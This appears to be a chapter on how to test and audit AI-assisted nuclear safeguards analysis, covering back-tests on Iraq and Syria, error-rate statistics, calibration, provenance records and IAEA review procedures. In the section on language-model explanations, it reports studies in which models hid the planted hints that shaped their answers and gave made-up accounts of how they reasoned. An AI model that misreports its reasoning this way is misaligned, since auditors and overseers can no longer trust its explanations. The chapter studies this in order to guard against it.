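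| Rules | Run small cases with answers fixed in advance | That the rules describe how real programmes work |
| Image and sensor classifiers | Use places and instruments that were absent from the training data | That the thing in the picture or sample means what the rules say it means |
| Final judgement | Use past cases, invented cases and smaller questions that resolve | That the error rates will hold for the next state |

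A single score for extraction can hide serious errors. If 95% of the facts in a set of documents concern locations and 5% concern ownership, a model can get every ownership fact wrong and still score 95%. Developers should separately score the relations that the rules depend on. The experts should also list the facts in each document before they see the software's output, because a reader who starts from the output tends to overlook what it omits.

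Entity matching means working out which real person, firm or object a name refers to. In the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management's *Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information Analysis* (2018), Ian Stewart, Alexander Lee and Ahmed ElGebaly describe a small trial at King's College London. They used a public tool to link names in a text about Iranian missiles to entries in DBpedia. Of the 14 matches they list, they judged eight correct, five wrong and one probably wrong. The tool linked one missile to a fighter jet with the same name, and a man called Steve Rodan to a Glasgow-born politician with the same name. They left out 14 other matches, such as "Iran" and "Missile", as too generic. If all of those were correct, including them would raise the share of correct matches from 57% to 79%, but the tool would be no better at matching the names an analyst needs.

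Rules are easier to test because the developer can write down the right answer. For the rule about Building B, one test case might contain an undeclared building with a centrifuge cascade, and the reasoner should report a possible plant. In another, the deadline for declaring the building has not passed, and the reasoner should add nothing. Developers can check the tests by deleting one condition from a rule and running every test again. If they all still pass, none of them covers that condition.

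Some tests don't need a known answer. The probability for State S should stay the same if an analyst renames the state, or enters the defector's report or the same reactor twice. If it changes, the system has a fault, whatever State S is really doing. The probability may still be wrong even if the system is consistent enough to pass every test.

### A perfect score on simulated data

Researchers at the University of Sharjah reported in 2026 that their software had classified uranium into categories without error, using simulated detector data. Simulation is attractive because it gives developers as many correctly labelled examples as they want. The perfect score shows that the software can tell the categories apart under the simulated conditions, but not how it would perform with a worn detector, an unexpected container or radiation from the next room, unless the simulation reproduced these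 accurately.

Real detectors also have irregularities that a simulation can miss. The IAEA is adopting the H3D M400, a different detector from the one simulated in Sharjah, as its main instrument for measuring enrichment in the field, according to *Data-driven optimization of pixelated CdZnTe spectrometers for uranium enrichment assay* (2025). The M400 has four crystals, each divided into an 11 by 11 grid, and its performance varies across them. A simulation that gave all 484 grid elements the same response would make the task easier than it is with a real detector.

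At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Bae and Hu tested a model on real M400 measurements (*Machine learning framework for predicting uranium enrichments from M400 CZT gamma spectra*). It correctly classified 99.35% of the samples of one uranium oxide, which is lower than the Sharjah score but much better evidence of how software would perform in the field. However, Bae and Hu used the declared enrichments as the correct answers. Those declarations are probably accurate, but inspectors carry the instrument because a declaration might be false. Even a perfect reading applies only to the container in front of the detector, and the state may have others.

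Borders, Glenski and colleagues (2021), in *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop*, describe the same difficulty across the field. Developers train algorithms in one environment and users deploy them in another, and patterns from controlled experiments may not carry over to the many ways a state could pursue a weapon. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the report of a January 2025 workshop, suggests experimenting with synthetic data while checking how well it works in real situations.

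### Is the reactor running?

In *Inferring the Operational Status of Nuclear Facilities with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gastelum and Shead tested a classifier on real photographs to find out whether a plume of steam from a cooling tower could show that a nuclear power plant was operating. A convolutional neural network is a kind of program widely used to recognise objects in pictures.

Researchers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr with five phrases, took the top 1,000 results for each and removed duplicates, which left 4,460 pictures. They labelled every picture by hand and found the outside of a curved cooling tower in 1,803 and a steam plume in 1,193. Their model identified towers and plumes with over 90% accuracy.

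A score like this should be compared with what a program would get by always giving the same answer. About 73% of the pictures had no plume, so always answering "no plume" would have been right about 73% of the time on the full collection. Always answering "no tower" would have scored about 60%. The model did better, but by less than "90%" might suggest to someone who assumes that guessing scores 50%.

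Gastelum and Shead also tested separately whether a plume indicates an operating reactor. For the 272 tower pictures with a recorded location in the United States, they searched overhead images for a nuclear plant within 40 miles. They excluded towers that belonged to coal plants or had no recognisable plant nearby, which left 236 pictures from 22 nuclear sites. Of these pictures, 27.1% came from sites where the plant had shut down or never opened. They judged the combination of tower and plume a successful signature.

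The 236 pictures include about eleven of each site, and photographs of the same idle plant mostly repeat the same fact. For a claim about nuclear plants in general, the sample size is therefore closer to 22. All the plants are in one country and have a type of cooling tower that many reactors lack. A plant cooled by seawater can run at full power without producing a cooling-tower plume, so the absence of one means little unless the analyst knows how the plant is cooled. Gastelum and Shead present the work as a proof of concept and expect real safeguards signatures to be more complicated.

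They propose using such a model to find pictures, to send the doubtful ones to an analyst first, or to flag a picture that conflicts with a state's declaration. A developer would need a different test for each use. A model that finds pictures for an analyst to review can raise many false alarms and still be useful, because she will discard them quickly. One that flags conflicts with declarations must raise far fewer, since each flag implies that a state has reported something wrongly.

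There are fewer images of plants other than reactors. Avalos (2023), in slides for a university workshop, reported about 40 to 50% accuracy for a program that classified satellite images of fuel-cycle facilities, and thought it hard to trust a result from fewer than 500 images. Laboratory data can also be scarce. Lambert, Borghetti and Bickley (2026), in *Uranium chemical compound classification using sub-images and statistical machine learning*, had 1,906 microscope images for 13 classes of uranium compound, an average of about 147 per class, though the classes were uneven in size. Developers who cut large images into pieces to get more examples must keep all the pieces of one image in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the program may do well in testing by recognising the image a piece came from.

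The IAEA workshop recommended that the agency build its own benchmarks for satellite imagery, under the conditions in which inspectors would use it. The agency's safeguards symposium in November 2026 would have been a natural place to present results. *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026) listed AI deployment and the oversight of AI tools among the topics. Xinhua's report on the opening and WAM's *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear non-proliferation at IAEA Safeguards Symposium* (2026) cover themes and attendance but include no test results.

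### Six interviews about usefulness

Hohimer and colleagues proposed evaluating the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Reasoner, a prototype applied to the Czech fuel cycle, by interviewing about six safeguards experts, one at a time. Each expert would first describe how she would investigate a country without the software. The interviewer would then guide her through the same task with it, asking at each step whether a feature helped and why.

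The plan explicitly excluded checking whether the software worked correctly. It also postponed measured comparisons with and without the software until the developers had built a better interface. They considered a substantial evaluation premature and too costly at that stage. This was a reasonable order for a prototype, since there is little point in measuring the accuracy of a tool that nobody wants. The interviews could have helped the developers decide what to build next, but could not have produced an error rate.

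Praise from the six experts would have been weak evidence even that the software was useful. Each expert would have used it on her second attempt at the task, when people tend to work faster anyway, and with one of its promoters guiding her. One proposed question was what she would do on discovering that a country "is consuming fuel but has no fuel fabrication facilities". That wording assumes that a country has no such facilities if the system lists none. The same assumption is the weakest step in the Czech demonstration, and an expert answering the question would have had no reason to notice it.

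The demonstration script gives the number of Russian plants that could have made the fuel as two and, in the next sentence, as three, a small error that a correctness check might have caught. The developers' starting questions, such as which fuel-cycle facilities a country has and where its fuel is enriched, would make good test cases if somebody wrote down the right answers first.

A better trial would give analysts countries they had not worked on and randomly assign who used the software for each country. Judges would then score the assessments without knowing which ones had involved the software. The trial should measure what analysts conclude with the software, because the IAEA expects AI to assist analysts. Its workshop report rules out AI that replaces them or recommends safeguards conclusions.

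### Running past cases again

Back-testing means running the system on a past case using only the evidence available at the time. The developer chooses a cut-off date and removes every report that reached analysts after it, even if the report describes an earlier event. With a cut-off of 1990, for example, the developer removes a report published in 1997 about a laboratory that operated in 1988.

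**Iraq before 1991** can be used to test whether the system would have caught a programme that inspectors missed. In the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management, Jacques Baute, who headed the IAEA's information management division, describes a September 2000 workshop that compared what the agency had since learned about the programme with what open sources contained before the war began in January 1991. He believes the agency could have picked up a number of indicators in the 1980s if it had been collecting open sources. The workshop also showed that those sources had limits, including doubtful credibility.

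The participants knew which institutes and purchases had mattered, which no analyst knew in 1989. A fair back-test would give the system everything published about Iraq in the period, most of it irrelevant, and would also run it on other countries with the same cut-off date. If thirty countries with no secret weapons programme scored higher than Iraq, the indicators existed but would not have led inspectors to Iraq.

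**Iraq in 2002** can be used to test whether the system raises a false alarm. That October, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because it had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The Central Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for conventional rockets, and they were right, but their department still agreed on other grounds that Iraq was reviving the programme.

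A presidential commission examined the failure in 2005. Besides the mistake about the tubes, it found that daily intelligence summaries had made a few sources look like many corroborating reports. In its clearest example of reliance on one source, nearly everything the agencies believed about Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories came from a defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

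A developer can turn these findings into specific checks. The ontology should list rockets as a use for the tubes, and the software should count multiple reports from the same source only once. The developer should also run the case twice, first with the evidence available in October 2002 and then with the evidence available by 7 March 2003. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by the second date the IAEA had reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and had dismissed the letters about uranium from Niger as not authentic. A fairly high probability might have been defensible in October 2002, but a system that takes the inspections into account should give a lower one for March 2003.

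The Syrian case tests whether a system can separate two questions, whether a building is a reactor and whether it is part of a weapons programme. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor. American officials said the following spring that it had been a reactor, built with North Korean help. In 2011 the IAEA judged it very likely that the building was a reactor, though Syria denied that it was one. The Americans had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, partly because they had found no reprocessing plant.

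In August 2007, an outside system using only public sources would have had almost no relevant evidence on Syria. If it gave Syria a probability close to the base rate, its reasoning would be sound and the failure would be in collecting evidence. A developer who adjusted the rules until the system flagged Syria on the same evidence would probably create false alarms elsewhere. A government could rerun the case with its secret evidence to see whether the rules used it well.

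### Hindsight in the rules

A system tested on a past case can still contain knowledge gained from that case, even if developers remove all later reports. Iraq had tried to enrich uranium with electromagnetic separators, a method from the 1940s that most Western experts considered obsolete. An ontology written in 1989 might well have left it out. The IAEA began compiling its Physical Model after Iraq's effort was discovered, so a system based on that model already includes knowledge from the case. Developers can delete the rules and weights that came from Iraq before testing on Iraq, but the experts who write the replacements still know which method Iraq used.

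Historical cases are harder to use as tests for language models, because the models' training data includes later accounts of those cases. A model that extracts facts from a 1988 article about an Iraqi company may treat the company as suspicious because of what came out in 1991. Replacing the names of people and places may help. A developer can check by asking the model which country the disguised documents describe, and if it answers "Iraq", the test is compromised.

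Too many indicators and too few cases can also produce rules that fit by accident. Borders and colleagues describe this as the "small n, large p" problem: few events to learn from and a great many variables. Suppose a developer has ten past cases, five with a programme and five without, and 200 yes-or-no indicators that are really no better than coin tosses. Any one indicator has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten outcomes, so the chance that at least one of the 200 does so is about 18%. Now let the developer try every rule of the form "A and B". There are 19,900 pairs, and each has this chance of fitting all ten cases:

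(1/4)⁵ × (3/4)⁵ ≈ 0.00023

On average, between four and five worthless rules will get every case right. Each will look like a discovery, and an expert can usually think of a reason it makes sense.

Known cases are a biased sample because they are the programmes that somebody exposed. A system that catches them may be good only at catching the kind that get exposed. False suspicions also tend to stay secret unless they have very public consequences, such as the invasion of Iraq. For every past programme in the test, developers should include several apparently honest states with similar industries at the same date. They should write down the cases, the cut-off dates and the standard for passing before running any tests, and then report every result. If they change a rule after seeing the system fail on a case, they should treat that case as training data from then on.

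### What ten cases can show

Suppose the system passes. It catches all ten of the past programmes in the test, and its developer reports a miss rate of zero. Let *q* be the true miss rate and *n* the number of independent cases. The chance of no misses is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

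For ten cases this gives about 26%. A system that misses one programme in four would still catch all ten slightly more than 5% of the time.

| Cases | Misses | Highest miss rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 63% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 10 | 1 | 39% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 59 | 0 | just under 5% |
| 93 | 1 | just under 5% |

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, a developer needs to test the system on 59 independent cases with no misses. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of the upper limit on the miss rate for all but the smallest samples. There are too few known cases to run this test. Even generous lists of states that ever explored building a nuclear weapon have only about thirty names, and many of those efforts predate modern safeguards. Testing the system on Iraq in 1985, 1987 and 1989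 does not provide three independent cases, because the same people were running the same programme.

Honest states outnumber the known cases, so the false-alarm rate is somewhat easier to estimate. But showing that it is below 1% takes 299 honest states without a false alarm, and only about 180 states have comprehensive safeguards agreements. It is also uncertain whether all the states in the comparison group are honest.

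These limits hold only if the test cases resemble the ones to come. A million simulated cases can reduce the statistical uncertainty almost to nothing, but the resulting limit applies only to further cases from the same simulation. A vendor who quotes an error rate for whole-country judgements should therefore be able to list the countries behind it. If there are ten, an honest description of the result is "no misses in ten cases; the true rate could be as high as 26%".

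### Invented countries and planted errors

Developers can get more cases by inventing countries. They give each one an industry, a trade record and a set of reports, decide whether it has a weapons programme, and see what the system concludes without being given the answer. Invented countries are good for testing situations for which history offers no clear example, such as a chip factory that buys the same equipment as an enrichment plant, or a state with both an honest explanation for its activity and a hidden programme.

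The weakness of testing on invented countries is that they behave as their inventors expect. If the experts who wrote the system's rules also invent the countries, the system will do well because the rules and the countries reflect the same beliefs. A separate team should invent them without seeing the rules. That team could also start from the real records of a country that everyone believes to be honest and insert traces of an imaginary weapons programme. The system then has to find those traces among real misspellings, gaps and odd purchases, which are hard to invent convincingly. These test records need clear labels and a separate database, so that no analyst later mistakes them for evidence about the real country.

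Testers can plant errors to measure how well the system and its users catch mistakes, for example by altering a quantity, entering one company under two names, or adding a forged letter. Suppose a tester plants 20 errors and the reviewers find 15 of them, along with 30 genuine errors that nobody knew about. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the 30 are about three-quarters of all the genuine errors, so about ten remain. That assumption is usually optimistic, because testers tend to plant errors they can think of. The sample is also small, so the true detection rate could be as low as 54% at 95% confidence.

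### Questions that resolve

Whether a country has a secret programme may stay unknown for decades, but many of the smaller questions an analyst asks are answered within a year. Examples are whether inspectors will reach a certain plant by June, whether the next satellite picture will show a finished roof, and whether the customs authority will confirm that the valves went to the chip factory. If the system has to give a probability for each question, developers can measure its calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

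If a perfectly calibrated system assigns a 70% probability to a "yes" answer on each of 100 independent questions, about 70 of the answers should be "yes". By chance, the count would fall between about 61 and 79 in most trials. With only 20 questions, anything from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable, so a dozen good forecasts are very weak evidence of calibration. The questions must also be independent, because ten questions about access to ten Iranian sites may all depend on one decision in Tehran and so provide little more evidence than one question.

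A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the particular case, so calibration is not enough. If the answer to half of all the questions is yes, a system that gives a probability of 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, can distinguish this system from a more informative one. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The system that always gives 50% scores 0.25. One that gives 80% for half the questions and 20% for the others, and is also perfectly calibrated, scores 0.16.

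If a system is well calibrated on small questions, such as those about roofs or customs records, that is a reason to trust how it handles evidence, but it may not be as well calibrated on whether a state has a hidden nuclear programme. The small questions come up often, and analysts are corrected quickly when they get them wrong. Hidden programmes are rare. The starting probability might be 2%, and distinguishing a true 2% from a true 4% would take several hundred resolved cases. Small questions also tend to concern things that are easy to observe, whereas a state may be working to prevent observation of a nuclear programme.

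### States that respond to being watched

A state can respond to the way others watch it, so testers can't assume that its behavior will stay the same. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe three broad strategies. A state may build up its capability legally and put off deciding whether to build a weapon, work in secret, or rush openly for a weapon. States choose among these partly according to how good they think detection is, and may switch when their view of it changes.

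A miss rate from past cases describes states that were responding to the detection methods of their day. An indicator that distinguished proliferators well from other states in a back-test may stop working once states learn about a new system. If a supplier stops selling an item because it attracts attention, buyers in honest states will turn to other sellers, and their purchases may begin to look irregular.

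Nobody can measure in advance how much states' efforts to evade detection will reduce the system's performance. Allison and Herzog model a race between detection and evasion technologies, starting from assumed scores of 50 and 20, but they offer the result as a way to structure the argument rather than as a prediction. They note that analysts lack the data to specify the probabilities with confidence. A developer can still find out how much damage a particular adaptation would do by removing one kind of evidence at a time and rerunning the tests. If performance falls sharply without trade records, the system depends on them too heavily, even if it scored well with them. The detailed results should stay within the organisation, since a list of what the system misses would help a state hide a weapons programme.

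Test results, like the evidence, need an expiry date. An organisation that relies on the system should repeat the tests whenever it changes the rules, the data suppliers or the language model, and should compare recent alarms with what investigators later found. A fall in the number of alarms may mean that fewer states are doing anything suspicious, or that they have learned what triggers an alarm. Inspectors cannot tell which from the count alone, so they should also examine a few states chosen at random from those the system has not flagged.

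## Auditing how a conclusion was reached

Tests can show how often a system is right, but an official who receives an estimate of about 70% for State S also needs to know how the analysts reached it. An audit follows one conclusion back through the rules and evidence behind it. The audit may take place years later, when the state denies the conclusion and the analyst has changed jobs, so it depends on what the system stored when the conclusion was reached.

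### What an auditor must be able to do

| Task | What the system has to keep |
|---|---|
| Trace each claim to its source | The original file, the passage used, and every step in between |
| See every rule applied | The text of each rule in the version that ran |
| Rerun the assessment as it stood on a given date | Old facts, rules, reference databases and software, with the dates of their use |
| Remove a source and see what changes | Links from the source to everything that depends on it, including conclusions that analysts typed in |
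| Find who overrode what, and why | The old value, the new value, the person, the time and the reason |

A system can rerun a past assessment only if it records when each fact entered the database as well as when the fact was true in the world. Suppose an analyst enters a defector's report on 3 June, her office issues its assessment on 15 June, and investigators discover on 10 July that the defector lied. To judge the analyst's work, an auditor needs all the facts and rules that had been entered and not withdrawn by 15 June, including the report. An official deciding what to believe after 10 July needs a new assessment that leaves the report out. If the database deletes the report in July, nobody can reproduce the June assessment.

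Language models make reruns harder, because the same prompt can produce different text each time and vendors withdraw old models. The system should store the model's output with the prompt and the model's version, so that a rerun can use the stored output.

Overrides need particular care because many of them are correct. When a swipe sample doesn't fit a site's declared work, IAEA staff check whether someone mislabelled it, a laboratory made a mistake or another sample contaminated it, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). But "contaminated" is also a convenient label for a result that nobody wants to pursue, so the auditor needs to know who chose it and what evidence they had. Although the agency logs all activity on its safeguards systems, an ordinary security log records when an analyst opened a file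 but not why she discounted it.

The auditor also needs a list of what analysts rejected. Under the 2014 procedures, staff who judge an article irrelevant to safeguards do not evaluate it further. In 2025 the IAEA reported progress in using machine learning to collect and process information, and said it was developing tools to help analysts prioritise what they find in open sources. If software ranks an important article too low for anyone to read, the finished assessment will not show that it was missed. An auditor with access to the rejected items can estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample.

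### When the analyst has left

Colleagues can fill gaps in an agency's records only while they still work there. Hohimer and colleagues' report includes an account by the presenter of the Czech demonstration, a former open-source analyst at the IAEA. She said analysts shared results by putting documents in a group folder, where "the provenance and the analysis can be lost". They could also use a SharePoint site, but the agency was still working out procedures for it. She added that 60% of the professional staff rotated out every seven years, and some left sooner.

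If 60% of staff leave within seven years, and everyone is equally likely to leave in any year, an analyst has a 40% chance of still being there after seven years, and the chance that both she and her reviewer are there is 16%. After twenty years, her own chance is about 7%. This matters for cases like Iran, where the agency's 2025 assessment dealt with work that ended in the early 2000s. The 60% figure comes from a spoken remark rather than a staffing table, but even at half that turnover, her chance after twenty years would be only 36%.

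The developers suggested that analysts could save and share their work in the reasoner, which would also help the agency retain knowledge. A saved graph records what an analyst concluded, but it includes her reasons only if the software prompted her for them when she entered the conclusion. By 2014 the IAEA was trying to capture critical knowledge before staff left. An interview in someone's last week is a poor substitute for a note made at the time, because people forget the alternatives they rejected.

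### PROV, a common format for provenance

Provenance is the record of where a fact came from and what was done to it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a standard for such records, called PROV, in 2013. PROV describes provenance using three basic categories. An *entity* is something with a history, such as a document or a fact. An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as an import or a translation. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

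Suppose an analyst imports a list of reactors, and the software extracts a fact about the Czech reactor Temelin 1. In PROV's vocabulary the record would be:

- import *used* reactor list
- Temelin fact *wasGeneratedBy* import
- Temelin fact *wasDerivedFrom* reactor list
- import *wasAssociatedWith* analyst

An auditor can follow these links backwards from a conclusion to its sources, or forwards from a source that proves false to everything that depends on it. W3C also published PROV as an OWL ontology, so the provenance can be stored in the same graph as the evidence. A triple holds only three items, so the builder has to give each statement, or small group of statements, its own identifier and attach the provenance to that identifier.

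PROV supplies a vocabulary, and builders decide what to record with it. PROV has no standard field for the confidence of an extraction or the version of a nuclear ontology, so builders must add these. A record can follow the standard and still be false, for instance if an analyst cites a report she never opened. PROV allows for this by letting users group provenance statements into a "bundle" and record the bundle's own provenance, including who wrote it.

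### From a database entry to a sentence

The rows below list all the steps the presenter took in the Czech demonstration. The confidence levels and reviewers are invented. Each row would also include the version of the ontology in use, such as 1.2.

| Row | Statement | Source or inputs | Extraction method or rule | Confidence | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temelin 1 is a Czech reactor | IAEA reactor database, saved copy | Automatic import | High | Data manager |
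| 2 | Temelin 1 is a power reactor | Row 1 and the reactor's listed properties | Classification rule | High | Fuel-cycle expert |
| 3 | Temelin 1 burns nuclear fuel | Row 2 | "Power reactors burn nuclear fuel" | High | Fuel-cycle expert |
| 4 | The database lists no Czech fuel fabrication plant | IAEA fuel-cycle database, saved copy | Query | High | Data manager |
| 5 | The fuel comes from abroad | Rows 3 and 4 | Analyst's inference, assuming that the database is complete | Medium | Fuel-cycle expert |
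| 6 | Russia makes the fuel | Row 5, trade agreements, and Russian plants that could make it | Analyst's assumption | Low | None |

An auditor who reads down the fourth column will find two problems. The rule in row 3 fails for a reactor that has shut down, so it needs a condition about operating status. Row 6 is a guess that nobody reviewed. With the record in front of her, the analyst could write:

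> Temelin 1 was probably running on imported fuel in June 2012, assuming that the IAEA's list of fuel-cycle plants was complete. Russia may have supplied the fuel, but no delivery record in the file confirms this.

The word "probably" and the assumption come from row 5, and "may" comes from row 6. Russia did supply Temelin by 2012, but the auditor should still flag row 6, because the same guess would have been wrong when Westinghouse was the supplier.

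The reviewer field should include what the reviewer checked. According to the presenter, most of the agency's open-source analysts were social scientists, and some knew less about the fuel cycle than others. A colleague may confirm that a translation is accurate without checking the chemistry, but an entry that says only "reviewed" would suggest that she had checked both.

### The smallest set that yields the conclusion

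A reasoner can produce much of this record itself. A justification is the smallest set of facts and rules that yields a conclusion, in the sense that nothing in it is superfluous. If *K* is everything in the system and *c* is the conclusion, then a justification *J* is a part of *K* such that

*J* implies *c*, and no smaller part of *J* implies *c*

Suppose the conclusion is that State S has a possible undeclared enrichment plant at Building B, and *K* contains the rule about cascades, the three facts that the rule needs, and two more facts, that Building B has a fence and that State S has a reactor. The software removes one item at a time and uses the reasoner to check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, as with the fence, the software leaves the item out; if it doesn't, as with the cascade, the software puts the item back. After trying all six items, the software is left with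 the rule and its three facts. This would take too long for a graph with millions of facts, so programs first build a small set that yields the conclusion and then trim it.

A conclusion can have more than one justification. Suppose the reasoner can infer the cascade from either a photograph or a delivery record. An auditor who deletes only the photograph, then only the delivery record, sees no change either time. She might decide that neither source matters, although deleting both would remove the conclusion. The system should therefore list the smallest combinations of sources whose loss would overturn the result. Here one combination is the photograph and the delivery record, and another is the record of State S's declarations alone.

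The number of justifications can grow quickly. If a conclusion needs ten facts and each has two independent supports, it has 2¹⁰ (1,024) justifications. Nobody will read them all, so the display should start with the items that appear in every justification.

A probability has no justification in this strict sense, because every finding may change it a little. The nearest equivalent is to remove a source and everything derived from it, then recalculate. In the example with three reports, removing the defector lowers the estimate for State S from 72% to 34% if the other two reports are independent of him. If all three reports originate with him, the estimate falls to the base rate of 2%, which shows that the 72% counted the same source more than once.

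### What a justification leaves out

A justification can be complete and logically valid even if a premise is false. If analysts in 2002 had entered Curveball's story about mobile weapons laboratories into a reasoner, it could have derived that the laboratories existed without making a logical error. The justification would have led an auditor to his testimony, but she would have needed other evidence to find out that he had invented it.

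Missing facts are harder to notice, and so are facts that the system holds but doesn't use. In the logic behind OWL, adding a fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. Suppose the graph also holds a hospital's order for medical isotopes from Building B. The order is an innocent explanation for the centrifuges, but it plays no part in deriving "possible undeclared enrichment", so it doesn't appear in the justification. An auditor should therefore also ask for everything the system holds about Building B that the justification leaves out.

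A rule can be badly chosen even when every fact it is applied to is true. The IAEA compares states' declarations of depleted uranium with a database of radiotherapy centres, because some medical equipment uses the metal as shielding. A mismatch is a good reason to ask the state a question. But if a builder wrote the rule "a state with radiotherapy equipment and no declared depleted uranium has made an incomplete declaration", the system would wrongly flag states whose hospitals use lead or tungsten instead. The justification would include the rule but not the exception its author forgot, so someone who knows the equipment has to read it.

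### Explanations from language models

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. A justification comes from the same rules and facts as the conclusion, but a language model's explanation of why Building B is suspicious may not be faithful.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In a safeguards office, the hint might be a supervisor's note that Building B is surely an enrichment plant. A model could adopt that opinion and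 then cite only a photograph of the building as evidence.

Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), examined a model's internal activity while it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one. That method gives the correct answer, but the model had not used it.

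Other results are more encouraging. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) measured how often models gave contradictory answers to a question and its reverse, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and defended both. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that models nearly always disclosed using a hint if they had to work through several written steps to use it. Written reasoning therefore seems more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. All these models are now old, and the results depend heavily on the test, so a builder should test the model she intends to use with hints planted in her own files.

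By August 2025 the IAEA had introduced a chatbot in its Department of Safeguards that runs on an offline language model, and it described the benefit as streamlined administrative support. Running a model offline protects confidential data but doesn't make its explanations more faithful. If analysts use such a model to explain a conclusion, it is safer to have it restate the reasoner's justification in plain words, with each sentence linked to a fact or rule. A reviewer can then check the wording against the justification, which remains the official record.

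### How the IAEA and US intelligence check their work

The IAEA already reviews its assessments in several stages. For each state with a safeguards agreement, a state evaluation group led by a country officer assesses the information and writes a report. The group's division reviews the report, and the division's director clears it. A departmental committee and subcommittee then examine it, and a section in the office of the department's head checks its quality. The committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who reports to the Board.

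Peer review is another check. According to the IAEA, the head of the Department of Safeguards appoints temporary teams from within the department each year to review the evaluations of selected states. The teams report good practices, weaknesses and recommended actions to senior management. Colleagues are well placed to do this because they understand the fuel cycle and are already allowed to handle confidential files.

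But the reviewers work for the department whose conclusions they review, and people with the same training can miss the same things. The IAEA's 2025 account doesn't give the number of states reviewed or how often a review changed a conclusion, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the reviews are. The agency's two internal quality audits that year checked laboratories against international standards, not the reasoning about a state. In 2014 the IAEA said that structured methods minimise the effect of individual bias, but it gave no measurements. It could test this claim by having two groups assess the same state separately and comparing their results.

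American intelligence agencies concentrate on what a finished report must contain. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, separate information from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain any change from earlier judgements. Directive 206 requires them to cite their sources in the reports they distribute and to describe factors that affect a source's quality, such as its age, its access to the information and the possibility of deception. These rules would have exposed the problem in row 6 of the Temelin record by requiring the analyst to label that entry an assumption.

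The two directives were written for prose reports. A citation can lead a reader to a customs record without showing which rule led to the purchase being treated as suspicious. The system's builder could reasonably treat the ontology as one of the "methodologies" whose quality Directive 203 requires analysts to describe, and attach the rules to the report. Neither directive requires an agency to be able to rerun an old assessment.

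Rules written for AI add little so far. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security that required agencies to warn readers when they distributed intelligence analysis based solely on AI output. The Trump administration has since revoked other Biden policies on AI, so a builder would need to confirm the framework's status before relying on it. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

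### Secrecy and the right to reply

A full audit trail would contain almost everything a state needs to identify an informant, who could then go to prison or be killed. It would also contain designs and business information that other states gave the IAEA in confidence, and they might give less if the agency passed the material on. The trail could also help a state evade detection. The agency therefore gives staff access to safeguards information only if their duties require it, and it isolates the most sensitive material from the internet.

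The assessed state often knows things that no analyst does. It may be able to show that the valves went to a chip factory, but only if someone tells it that the valves are the issue. Telling it is fair and also practical, because a wrong accusation is likely to go uncorrected if nobody can answer it.

The state being assessed already knows much of the evidence. According to the IAEA, most of its information comes from states' own declarations and from its inspections and other safeguards work. Only a very small part comes from governments and others reporting on another state. The agency found some of that material credible and some not, so the evidence a state is least able to answer includes reports that proved unreliable.

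If a satellite image shows buildings that are missing from a site map, or a scientific paper describes work with undeclared material, the agency first asks the state for clarification. It says it can resolve most concerns raised by outside information. The agency can ask about a building without revealing who mentioned it, so for many suspicions it can protect its source and still let the state reply.

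The conflict is sharpest when the evidence is a secret document. In 2008 the IAEA reported that it had received much of the information about alleged Iranian weapons studies only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries. It would have wanted to see the originals whether it was innocent and needed them to prove forgery, or guilty and trying to find the leak, so its interest in them was not evidence either way.

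A reply also belongs in the record even if it doesn't settle the matter. The IAEA (2026) told its Board that it had warned Iran in a letter on 29 January 2026 that, without declarations, reports and access, it could not conclude that there had been no diversion. It also reported Iran's reply of 2 February, which attributed the situation to attacks and continuing threats. A reader can compare the two positions. That is harder with the agency's 2025 assessment of Iran, which the IAEA based on "all safeguards-relevant information available to the Agency". The phrase covers both inspectors' samples and foreign intelligence, and a reader can't tell from it which items were decisive.

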